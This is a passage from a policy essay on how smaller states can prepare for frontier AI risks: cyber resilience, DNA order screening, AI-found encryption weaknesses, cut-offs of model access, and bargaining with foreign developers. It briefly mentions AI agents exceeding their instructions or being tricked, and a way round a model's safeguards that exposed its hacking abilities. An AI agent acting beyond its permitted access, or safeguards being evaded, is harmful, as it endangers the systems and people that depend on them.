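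A country's list of critical systems should include those that move money and goods, as well as those that protect life. Costa Rica's customs system might not have qualified on danger to life alone, but its failure held up trade across the country. The list should also include suppliers that several services share, such as the company that runs patient records for most hospitals or the foreign cloud service through which their staff log in. A small country often has only one payment clearing system and one grid operator, so its list is shorter, but the failure of almost anything on it would affect the whole country.

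### Patching faster

In 2017 a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier. Organisations now have much less time to install fixes, because a model can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, as Epoch AI showed in a test on Firefox.

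If attackers need two days to turn a fix into a working attack, an organisation that installs fixes after 30 days is exposed for 28 days each time. Installing them after seven days would cut that to five days, a reduction of 82 percent. Those five days still matter for systems that anyone on the internet can try to enter, such as a hospital's remote-access system, so these should be fixed first.

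Installing a fix on every machine at once is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A hospital can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later. A national cyber agency can help by scanning the country's internet-facing systems every day and phoning the owners of any that have a dangerous flaw. This costs little and helps the smallest organisations most.

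Some equipment will never get security fixes because its maker has stopped supporting it. A hospital may have a scanner that works well but runs on software from 2012. The hospital can replace the scanner, at great cost, or disconnect it from any system it does not need to function.

### Separating networks

An attacker who breaks into one computer usually still has to cross the network to reach anything valuable, and separating networks makes that harder. If a hospital's old scanner can only send images to one server, for example, an attacker who takes it over cannot use it to reach anything valuable. Staff who administer patient records should have separate accounts for that work, and none of those accounts should be able to delete the backups.

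The same rules should apply to AI agents. A hospital's booking agent needs access to the appointment calendar but not to the drug dispensing system. If its access is limited to the calendar, that is all it can damage if it exceeds its instructions or someone tricks it.

Lost staff time and annoyance are a bigger burden of separation than the price of equipment. Doctors will look for a way round a barrier that adds two minutes per patient, and an engineer may open a temporary connection that stays in place for three years. The agency or an outside tester should try to cross the barriers at least once a year.

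### Rehearsing failure

Backups are useful only if someone can restore them quickly. A hospital should keep one copy offline, where an attacker on its network cannot reach it, and time a full restoration. It may find that copying the data back takes four days, or that the instructions are stored on the system they are meant to restore.

Staff also need to practise working without the system. A hospital could switch off its booking software on a quiet afternoon and run the clinic on paper. In a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, the Five Eyes agencies similarly tell company boards that it "is not enough to have controls" and that leaders must also be confident the controls will work in a real incident.

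A national exercise should simulate several failures at once. For example, hospitals may plan to borrow staff from one another, but an attack on their shared software supplier would leave none with staff to spare. Another exercise should cut off access to a foreign AI model without notice, as happened in June 2026.

### Setting duties through supervisors

Organisations often postpone this work because it costs money now and prevents a loss that may never come. A supervisor can make delay harder without waiting for a new law. On 15 May 2026, the month after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They judged that current models were already more capable at cyber tasks than a skilled practitioner, and worked faster and at lower cost.

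The authorities expect boards to understand the risk and weigh it when deciding how much to spend on replacing unsupported systems. Firms should find and fix flaws faster, including those in open-source software and outside suppliers' products. They should also limit what an attacker can reach, consider automated defences and be able to recover quickly.

The authorities say in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) nevertheless reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank that ignored it would struggle to argue after a breach that it had not been warned. The statement was cheap and quick to produce, and a bank supervisor in a much smaller country could issue a similar one.

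The weakness is that the statement contains no deadlines or measurable targets. Two banks can both claim to repair flaws "more quickly" when one takes three days and the other takes three weeks. A smaller state could keep the same areas and attach something that an inspector can check:

| Area in the British statement | A duty that an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Governance | The board takes part in one exercise a year based on an AI-driven attack |
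| Vulnerabilities | The firm repairs a critical flaw in an internet-facing system within three days or takes the system offline |
| Suppliers | The firm keeps a current list of suppliers whose failure would stop payments, with a fallback for each |
| Protection | No single account can reach both the payment system and its backups |
| Recovery | The firm restores payments from an offline copy within 24 hours, in a yearly test |

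The three days and 24 hours are starting points, and the supervisor should adjust them after the first round of tests. The supervisor could also bring the banks together every month to compare attacks and repairs. British authorities and firms already have a standing group for operational resilience, and a country with ten banks could do this by phone.

Banks can afford such duties, but a rural water company with two technicians probably cannot, and fining it would leave even less money for repairs. Before the duties start in sectors like water and health, the supervisor should establish what the weakest organisations need, and the finance ministry should pay for some of it.

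### Checking orders for DNA

States can guard against biological harm at a physical step, the purchase of DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually order pieces of DNA from a specialist company. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If a sequence matches, a biologist examines the order and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

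Not all suppliers screen orders, and a determined buyer can get past many that do. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A buyer can also split an order among companies so that none sees the whole, or make short pieces on a benchtop machine. AI tools make screening harder because they can design proteins that may work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence.

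A country without DNA synthesis firms can regulate buyers. It can require universities, hospitals and companies to order only from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and make this a condition of research grants and laboratory licences. Inspecting parcels would achieve little, since dangerous and harmless DNA look identical in a tube. The country can also register benchtop DNA synthesisers and allow only those with built-in screening to be sold. Non-profit groups such as SecureDNA offer free screening tools.

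The most useful contribution may be a named official whom foreign suppliers can call. A company on another continent may not know whether a small institute in Tartu or Dunedin exists, or whether it has a licence to work with a pathogen. The official could find out within a day. If the country's laboratories placed 20,000 orders a year and one in 100 prompted a call, the official would receive fewer than one call per working day. Suppliers could also report refused orders to the same official, who might notice one person trying several companies.

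These rules would cover only purchases within the country, so someone abroad could still order DNA from a careless supplier and start an outbreak that crosses the border. A small state therefore gains a great deal if the countries that do host synthesis firms make screening compulsory, and it should press them to do so.

### When AI weakens encryption

Most encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which are both widely used. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics that should withstand attacks by such a computer, and governments had planned to move to it over several years.

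AI has now given them another reason. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the American post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

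Governments and companies learned of this at different times:

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Date withheld | The US government | The weaknesses, reported by the two companies |
| By 3 December | Britain's cyber agency | That the discovery was new and valid, through classified channels from its American partner |
| By 3 December | Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic | Its chief executive said only that it had been briefed "on something" |
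| 2 December | The public | That AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
| 5 December | The public | Which two companies were involved, and that the new standards were unaffected |

The British details come from *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), and the remark about Cloudflare comes from *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that Australian agencies joined the American and British ones in urging a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. Nobody has published a full list of the governments that received details. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, so other governments depended on its judgement as well as the companies'.

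The model clause on incident reporting would not have helped, because its five events do not include a researcher in a laboratory finding a mathematical weakness. A state could add a sixth event for discoveries that weaken widely used security technology, but telling fifty governments how to break encryption would almost guarantee a leak. The developer should instead have to tell each government only which technology to replace and how urgently, and keep the method secret.

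#### Switching without the details

A state without inside information can still act because it already knows the remedy, which is to replace systems that use RSA or elliptic curves. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that all such systems were affected. That may prove too broad, but they needed replacing anyway.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, recommends listing where an organisation uses cryptography, assessing the risk to each system, choosing which to move to new cryptography first, making the change and keeping suppliers informed. It also advises asking suppliers early whether essential products can switch in time. Suppliers may not answer a small customer, so the government could send one set of questions on behalf of every ministry and hospital.

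Some information needs protection sooner because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later. A simple test is to add the years the information must stay secret to the years the switch will take. If the total is longer than the old encryption is likely to hold, the switch is already late. For health records that must stay private for 30 years, on a system that will take four years to replace, the old encryption must last 34 years. A bus timetable doesn't need this protection, but the signature on the software that runs the buses does.

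Government timetables now look slow compared with those of the AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Britain wants the highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. According to the security company Cyble, Australia wants organisations to have a plan by the end of 2026, start with critical systems by the end of 2028 and finish by the end of 2030. In the United States, a June 2026 order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

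A smaller state should move its diplomatic, defence and health systems to post-quantum encryption well before 2030. It can leave much of the rest to automatic updates. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the new discovery, so there is no reason to begin with household banking. For systems that cannot switch yet, American guidance suggests that larger versions of existing algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may serve as a stopgap, but a small state cannot tell how much a larger key would help without knowing the weakness.

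The new algorithms may need replacing too. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no live system used HAWK. In late November the company published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. It said the results lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice but had no practical consequences for today's systems. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) concludes that readiness now depends more on being able to change algorithms than on trusting any one of them.

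Estonia has already replaced the cryptography on its identity cards once. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 cards. The government suspended the affected certificates, and people updated their cards remotely from RSA to elliptic curves. The country now has to plan another change, but its experience should help. States buying identity cards or power meters with a ten-year life should insist on being able to replace the cryptography remotely.

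### Who gets the best models for defence

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to search their own systems for flaws. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used security AI extensively saved over $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations probably had better security in other ways, so AI may not account for all of the savings.

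Access to the strongest models has been uneven. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 unnamed organisations. The US government and Britain's AISI also had access. The European Union received an offer of access after talks, and OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own cyber model. Chatham House objected in early June that the rest of the world had been left out.

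Anthropic then extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off foreign access (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

#### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable. The rule applied worldwide and covered foreigners working legally in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the apparent trigger was a way round the models' safeguards that exposed their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, and firms that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task.

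A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Otherwise, only approved American institutions could use it. On 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, Anthropic restored international access to Fable with tighter safeguards.

Lawyers described this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. An earlier American rule, from January 2025, would have given eighteen close allies preferential access, but the Trump administration withdrew it before its main obligations began. The underlying export powers remained in force, so the US government could issue a similar order again.

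The 19-day interruption probably did little direct damage to national defences, since a hospital can fix basic security failings without Mythos. An interruption would be much worse during an attack, or after the country's defenders had handed most of their work to the model.

### Four ways to keep access

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection, including open-weight models, shared regional capacity and guarantees from producer states. The table shows what four remedies cost and what each might have done on 12 June.

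| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract guarantee | Legal work and probably a higher price | Help with moving to another model, but no continued access |
| Government agreement | Diplomatic effort and concessions to the producer state | Possibly an early exemption |
| Stored open weights on domestic hardware | Machines and a few engineers | Immediate access to a weaker model |
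| Shared regional capacity | A share of the machines and staff, plus slow negotiations | Immediate access to a weaker model, if partners had agreed who came first |

A contract can require a company that receives an export order to give as much notice as the law allows, return the customer's data in a usable form and refund unused fees, but it cannot oblige the company to break the order. The customer should therefore keep a second supplier ready and test the switch every few months. If both suppliers are American, though, the next US export order may cover both.

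**Government agreements.** Only an agreement with the producer state involves the government that can cut off access. A smaller state might seek trusted-partner status before the next order, with a promise of notice and continued access for hospitals and cyber agencies. Chatham House warns that aligning with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Similarly, European governments built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington could still deny them GPS.

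**Stored weights.** Keeping a copy of Kimi K3 costs very little, because its 2.8 terabytes fit on an ordinary large drive, but running it is expensive. Two servers with eight specialised chips each could hold the model with some room left for serving users. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, the servers would cost about $560,000 a year, and three engineers might cost as much again. This setup would serve a cyber agency and some critical operators, but not a whole economy.

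The machines that run the stored model should be in the country, or a foreign government could cut off access to them as well. Their operators should use the model regularly so that they know how to run it in an emergency. The stored model will be weaker than the best closed models. At the recent pace, it might be about five months behind them on cyber tasks, but in June 2026 the strongest open-weight models were considerably worse than Mythos.

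China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. It could not recall copies that other countries already held, so a state should download each strong model soon after its release. If open releases stopped, those copies would fall further behind newer models every month. Winter-Levy describes a "chokepoint world" in which progress is fast and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives keeps growing. In that world, stored weights would be of limited use against an attacker with a frontier model.

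**Regional sharing.** Five states with two servers each could pool all ten. One state under attack could then use the whole pool for a week, which is far more than it could afford alone. If a self-spreading program hit all five at once, each would have the equivalent of only its own two servers. The partners should agree in advance what to do in that case, and each should hold its own copy of the model weights in case the arrangement fails.

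### How far resilience can go

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. Their argument has particular appeal for smaller states because a working backup helps regardless of which model the attacker used, and is just as useful after a fire or a faulty update.

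Attackers can adapt faster than defenders. A criminal gang can start using a new model this week, while a public hospital may need a year to buy a new server. Murphy and Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), focus on organisations with old systems and little money, which face stronger attackers but cannot use AI defences themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the point to whole countries that lack access to the best models.

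This is a serious objection to leaving resilience to each organisation, but the state can weaken it by providing some resilience centrally. Suppose 60 small councils each hired a security engineer at $150,000 a year, for a total of $9 million. A shared team of twelve would cost $1.8 million and could monitor all their networks, install urgent fixes and help with recovery. The team would still need someone at each council who knew the local systems, and it could not make an unsupported machine safe. It would also be a tempting target, because one stolen account could give an attacker access to all 60 networks.

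Some harms are too large for even a well-prepared country to absorb. If a country of five million faced a one in 1,000 chance each year of an engineered outbreak that would kill 1 percent of its population, the average toll would be 50 deaths a year, which might look modest in a budget paper. Better hospitals and faster vaccines might halve the toll, saving 25 lives a year on average, but an outbreak would still kill 25,000 people.

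A government can recover from a week without its customs system, and it should spend most of its cyber defence budget on making such recoveries quick. It cannot plan for an engineered pandemic in the same way. It should pay for masks, laboratories and vaccines in any case, but it should also fund DNA screening and early testing of models, and keep funding both even if neither finds anything for many years.

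## Getting foreign developers to comply

New Zealand can pass a law that requires tests and incident reports, but it cannot search OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or arrest its directors. New Zealand can fine OpenAI, shut it out of the market or stop buying its products. How much these measures matter to OpenAI depends largely on what it earns in New Zealand.

### What a company stands to lose

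A developer can comply with a law, stay and ignore it, or leave. If only money matters, it will comply when two conditions hold:

- cost of complying < chance of a fine × size of the fine
- cost of complying < profit lost by leaving

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, and the leading developers have grown quickly since. A developer that now earns $40 billion a year worldwide would earn $80 million of it in New Zealand if the country's share of its revenue matched its share of world economic output, about 0.2 percent. If half of that were profit, leaving New Zealand would cost the developer $40 million a year.

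A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $1.2 billion, or 30 years of that profit. The developer would leave New Zealand rather than pay it, and a court there could not reach most of its money. To stay, the developer might pay up to five years' profit, or $200 million. If it saw a 2 percent chance each year that a breach would lead to a $200 million fine, the expected fine would be $4 million a year.

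Australia, Canada, Korea, Singapore and New Zealand together produce about 6 percent of world output. On the same assumptions, the developer earns $2.4 billion a year in the five countries and would lose $1.2 billion a year in profit by leaving them all. Paying the full fine once would be cheaper than leaving for good, so the threat of a fine is credible. At the same 2 percent chance, the expected fine is $24 million a year.

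| Duty | Assumed yearly cost | New Zealand alone | Five states with one law and one fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send copies of documents already filed with the EU | $1 million | Complies | Complies |
| Run separate tests and write separate reports | $10 million | Ignores the duty | Complies |
| Change the model for all users | $200 million | Ignores the duty, and leaves if pressed | Complies only if a fine is fairly likely |

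The costs are rough guesses, but halving the developer's revenue would not change any of the answers. They would change for a much smaller economy. A country outside the EU with an economy the size of Estonia's would bring the developer about $16 million a year. The expected fine would be $0.8 million, so the developer might not even send the copies.

New Zealand cannot fix the problem in the second row by raising the maximum fine, because it could not collect more than about $200 million. It would do better to raise the chance of a fine above 5 percent, which two officials might manage by checking every filing on the day it is due. In the third row, the chance would need to be about one in six, which the five states could reach by testing every new model from the few companies the law covers.

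Companies also have reasons to comply that the calculation leaves out. Their lawyers dislike open breaches of the law, and banks and hospitals want suppliers that obey it. But a developer that writes a separate report for New Zealand may expect 50 other countries to ask for one, at a total cost of $500 million a year. It might leave a small market to discourage the others from asking.

If New Zealanders get $3 of value from every $1 they pay the developer, its departure would also cost them $160 million a year, four times what the company would lose. Rival models would reduce that loss and make it easier for the government to let the company leave. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries adopt AI widely so that companies lose more by cutting them off. Wide adoption also makes a cut-off more painful for the country, so it strengthens the government's bargaining position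 only if the country's hospitals and firms can switch suppliers.

None of this works on a laboratory that gives its weights away and earns nothing locally.

### Companies that held back

Companies rarely leave a country altogether. More often, they remove only the product that the law affects, which costs them far less. Canada's Online News Act, passed in 2023, required large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta, which valued news much less, has blocked it on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023.

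AI companies have also withheld or delayed products in Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming image-handling Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its licences for later versions excluded people and companies based there. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features because of an EU competition law, then released them on European iPhones about five months after the American launch. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *Navigating Europe’s AI Code of Practice Before the Clock Runs Out* argues that such delays keep useful tools from small restaurants and travel agencies.

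Companies that dislike a law have an incentive to blame it for delays, and neither Meta nor Apple was objecting to a duty to test for dangerous abilities. But companies willing to make 450 million Europeans wait will also make five million New Zealanders wait. A delay of a few months is worth accepting for protection against a grave danger, but not for a slight improvement in paperwork.

### Pressure from Washington

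The US government can retaliate against a state that tries to enforce its rules on American developers. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules hurt American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened to limit access to American chips for countries that kept such taxes or rules.

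New Zealand sells the United States roughly $5 billion of goods a year. An extra 5 percent tariff on those goods would cost up to $250 million a year, more than the largest fine New Zealand could expect to collect from the developer in the example.

In 2026 the pressure extended to which international groups states join. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, has 24 signatories. In July China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) reports that the United States warned states against joining both, on the grounds that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

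The warning comes from a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the draft never names China. The draft rules out membership of any "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", which could cover a group of allies that buys or tests AI together. Brookings also lists ways Washington might react to such a group, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud services and pressure through security ties.

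A smaller state can give US trade officials less reason to attack its law by applying the same duties to Chinese and American companies and asking for documents that California or the EU already requires. An official would struggle to describe a request for copies of those documents as extortion, but might still do so.

### Leicht's case against trying

Anton Leicht thinks states without a frontier developer should give up trying to influence how others build models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that a condition on entering a large market is in effect a rule about development, because no company will build a separate model to meet it. He expects such rules to fail as soon as a developer finds them too burdensome, because it can ask the US administration to press for relief.

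He says European privacy law succeeded because officials settled it before many politicians were paying attention. Each later law met resistance sooner. AI now interests heads of government, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules for American laboratories. He considers international agreements even less promising because the United States will not let other countries dictate its AI policy.

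Leicht also thinks the attempt does damage. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European imports. At home, campaigners who ask a government to use its influence for a global cause lose the trust they need to shape national policy. He would have campaigners work instead on defences against misuse, which he expects to hit rich but poorly prepared countries early, and on protecting people from economic harm. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

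The argument about scarce influence is addressed to safety campaigners, whose reputation in Washington need not concern a ministry in Wellington, but it also applies to governments. If New Zealand can make only one serious request of the United States this year, continued access to models for its cyber agency is probably worth more than a new testing duty. However, asking a company for a copy of an existing report uses very little influence, and a short law would not take many officials away from protecting hospitals.

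His objection to the EU's rules is also limited. He calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice a very effective tool, but doubts that the EU will enforce it when a developer strongly objects. He also questions whether its transparency requirements add much to California's law. He may be right about Europe and America, but a state outside both receives no confidential filings from either, so it has more to gain from imposing its own reporting duty.

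### Whether European rules protect other countries

European rules can spread if companies apply them everywhere or other states copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected both to happen with parts of the AI Act, two years before it became law. Other states have been slow to copy it. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, plus Peru, which has passed two AI laws but may lack the means to enforce them. A country such as Switzerland therefore depends mainly on whether companies choose to apply the European rules there.

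The most direct reply to Leicht is Iradukunda's view that companies will follow the EU's code everywhere because it applies to the model itself. The timing of the code's requirements supports this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company must assess a model's risks, and reduce any it finds unacceptable, before releasing the model or making a major update. A company that retrains a model to reduce those risks has little reason to offer the more dangerous version in New Zealand.

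Iradukunda and Leicht agree that companies will not build a separate model for Europe. Iradukunda concludes that the protection will spread beyond Europe, while Leicht concludes that Washington will treat the rule as interference.

Christoph counters that a company can vary its paperwork by country while the model stays the same. He makes an exception for frontier models, but only if the EU specifies early enough what must change in them. Model safeguards complicate both arguments, because many are filters outside the model that a company can switch on in Paris and off in Auckland without retraining.

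Hodes (2026) offers a different reply, which Schwab and colleagues summarise as "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared assessments and common standards, and then into market expectations that work much like regulation. Buyers can speed this up without a new law by all asking for the same things, and a developer would find it awkward to ask Washington to intervene against its own customers.

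#### What would settle it

A small institute could test part of this in a week by sending the same 500 dangerous requests to a model through ordinary accounts in Paris and in Auckland. If the model gave harmful answers 10 times in Paris and 25 times in Auckland, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred trials. That result would be strong evidence against Iradukunda's view.

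Equal rates would only weakly support Iradukunda's argument, because the company might have wanted those safeguards anyway. Comparing companies would give stronger evidence. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. If signatories' models became safer outside Europe after enforcement began in August 2026, and non-signatories' models did not, the code would be a likely cause.

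Christoph's point is easier to check, because Swiss and New Zealand officials can ask developers for the risk assessments they give the AI Office and count how many arrive.

The best test of Leicht's view will come when the Commission first orders an American developer to do something expensive. It is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lead to such an order. If the Commission enforces the order despite a tariff threat, his main argument will be much weaker. If it settles for a promise after a call from the US government, smaller states should expect no better. Hodes's view will be tested by whether developers rewrite their standard contracts after several governments demand the same terms.

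Until there is evidence of this kind, a smaller state should not rely on European enforcement.

### Testing together

The evaluation institutes already have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain coordinates it in 2026.

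In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and used both people and a language model to judge the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic judge both varied by language and type of harm. No single institute would have had staff who spoke all ten languages. A country like New Zealand could join such an exercise by contributing prompts in te reo Māori and a few people to judge the answers.

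Pooling also helps because many results are uncertain when they come from only a few attempts. If ten institutes each run ten attempts at a simulated attack, using the same tools, instructions and token limit, they can combine them into a sample of one hundred. If their setups differ, the results are hard to compare.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes that institutes agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report: the model version, the testers' access, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistics, the dangers covered and the known limits. An Australian regulator could then decide whether a test done for the EU met Australia's own standard. This is much easier than full mutual recognition because the institutes would not have to agree on how to test or on what counts as safe. It would also save developers money. In the earlier example,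 a company might spend $50 million a year meeting five countries' separate formats, compared with $10 million for one package they all accept.

Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have an arrangement that protects it well enough. Few small states seem to discuss this option. New Zealand could negotiate an arrangement now, ask for risk assessments and incident reports, and send its own findings in return. A developer might worry little about failing a New Zealand test unless the AI Office, which can impose much larger fines, also sees the result.

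Chatham House notes that the network was not designed for political action, but wants members to use it in a crisis to share warnings and support rapid response teams that can cross borders. It also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain host private channels between governments and companies. In another study, which Schwab and colleagues cite, Chatham House expects real coordination only after a crisis that crosses borders, and only where existing institutions can support it. That is a good reason to agree on emergency contacts and secrecy rules now. Since the United States belongs to the network, members should plan any bargaining with American companies elsewhere.

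### Buying together

Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, according to Brookings, compared with €10 billion of public money for the EU's planned AI computing centres. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and Korea to commit part of their spending to each other's suppliers, to help them raise money and grow. A smaller state can use the same method for the more modest purpose of getting safety terms from the developers it already buys from.

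Suppose governments account for 15 percent of the developer's revenue in the five states. That is $360 million a year, or $180 million in profit. Suppose also that all five insist on prompt incident reports, copies of risk assessments and the right to test each new version. If this costs the developer $10 million a year, it will probably agree. It would not spend $200 million on changing the model for those contracts alone. A government that buys the model can also enforce its terms by withholding payment, without going to a foreign court.

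The developer's obvious response is to offer one government a discount for dropping the terms. Members of a buyers' group should therefore commit to common minimum terms for a fixed period, such as three years, before any of them negotiates a price. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders and one company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the large American cloud companies. A buyers' group that publishes principles and lets each ministry sign its own contract would fail as Gaia-X did.

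World trade rules limit how far governments may favour suppliers by nationality. Terms that apply equally to every supplier are easier to defend under those rules, which is another reason to keep them focused on safety.

### Bargaining with chips and energy

Some states supply things frontier developers cannot do without. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* lists Taiwan's chip factories, Korean memory chips, Dutch lithography machines and Japanese chemicals. The Gulf states supply energy and money, and Australia and the Nordic countries supply minerals.

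Analysts disagree about whether to use these supplies as a threat. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment advise governments to look for leverage at such chokepoints, because it is valuable in almost every future they consider. Brookings warns that using the supplies to apply pressure would invite the confrontation smaller states want to avoid. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, calls Dutch export controls on the machines an "appealing desperation move" that might not serve the country's economy.

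Stopping the export of lithography machines is far too large a threat for most disputes, and no sensible government would do it over a late incident report. The possibility might discourage the US government from cutting an ally off from models altogether, and it does that best if nobody has to mention it.

Energy is better suited to an ordinary trade. Forethought suggests that countries host data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. A 300-megawatt centre running all year would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours, around 6 percent of New Zealand's electricity, so households would want to know how it would affect their power bills. In exchange for hosting the centre, the government could ask for a reserved share of its computers in an emergency, early notice of dangerous abilities and a test version of each model.

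However, a company cannot promise to disobey its own government. The American order of June 2026 covered foreign users everywhere, so a data centre outside Auckland would not have kept Mythos running for New Zealanders. Only an agreement with Washington could protect their access. The United Arab Emirates negotiated with Washington, offering money and energy for chips, and Leicht considers it the only smaller state to have bargained seriously over AI.

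The value of these offers depends on how fast the best models improve and how far they stay ahead of cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy's four scenarios combine these two factors, and the last column of the table applies the scenarios to the bargaining described here.

| Scenario | Progress | Lead of the best models | Position of a smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | It can hardly threaten to do without the best models. Chip inputs and energy count most |
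| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | It has time to negotiate a place among trusted partners |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | It can switch suppliers, but its contracts and laws date quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | A buyers' group works best, with several suppliers and time to agree on terms |

Late 2026 looks closest to the third row for general use, with open-weight models two or three months behind closed ones, and somewhat nearer the first row for cyberattacks. A small lead lets a government do without a closed developer that refuses its terms, but it also lets attackers download a model nearly as good from a laboratory that never needed the government's business.

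### Who writes the terms

A state that joins a group gains bargaining power but gives up some control over how the group uses it. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) examine who has had a say so far. They use "Global Majority" for economically marginalized countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. None of these countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, by July 2025, though five Latin American states had helped to negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues add that no African state helped to negotiate it, and that Cameroon and Ghana became observers only after the text was final.

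The evaluation network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. The languages and dangers it tests will tend to reflect the interests of those who fund the tests. Okolo and Raji object to giving poorer countries a marginal role in meetings or asking them to sign a finished text, and want them to help start such efforts. Their concern would also apply to a rich small state that adopted European rules by reference.

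Brookings proposes that members receive rights in proportion to what they contribute, with a supermajority for large decisions. That is fair for a shared computing centre, where Korea might pay a hundred times as much as a Pacific island state. It works badly for safety warnings, because an island with one hospital network needs the same alert as Korea on the same day. A group could weight votes on spending by contribution but give every member equal access to warnings and the right to add one test of its own to the programme each year.

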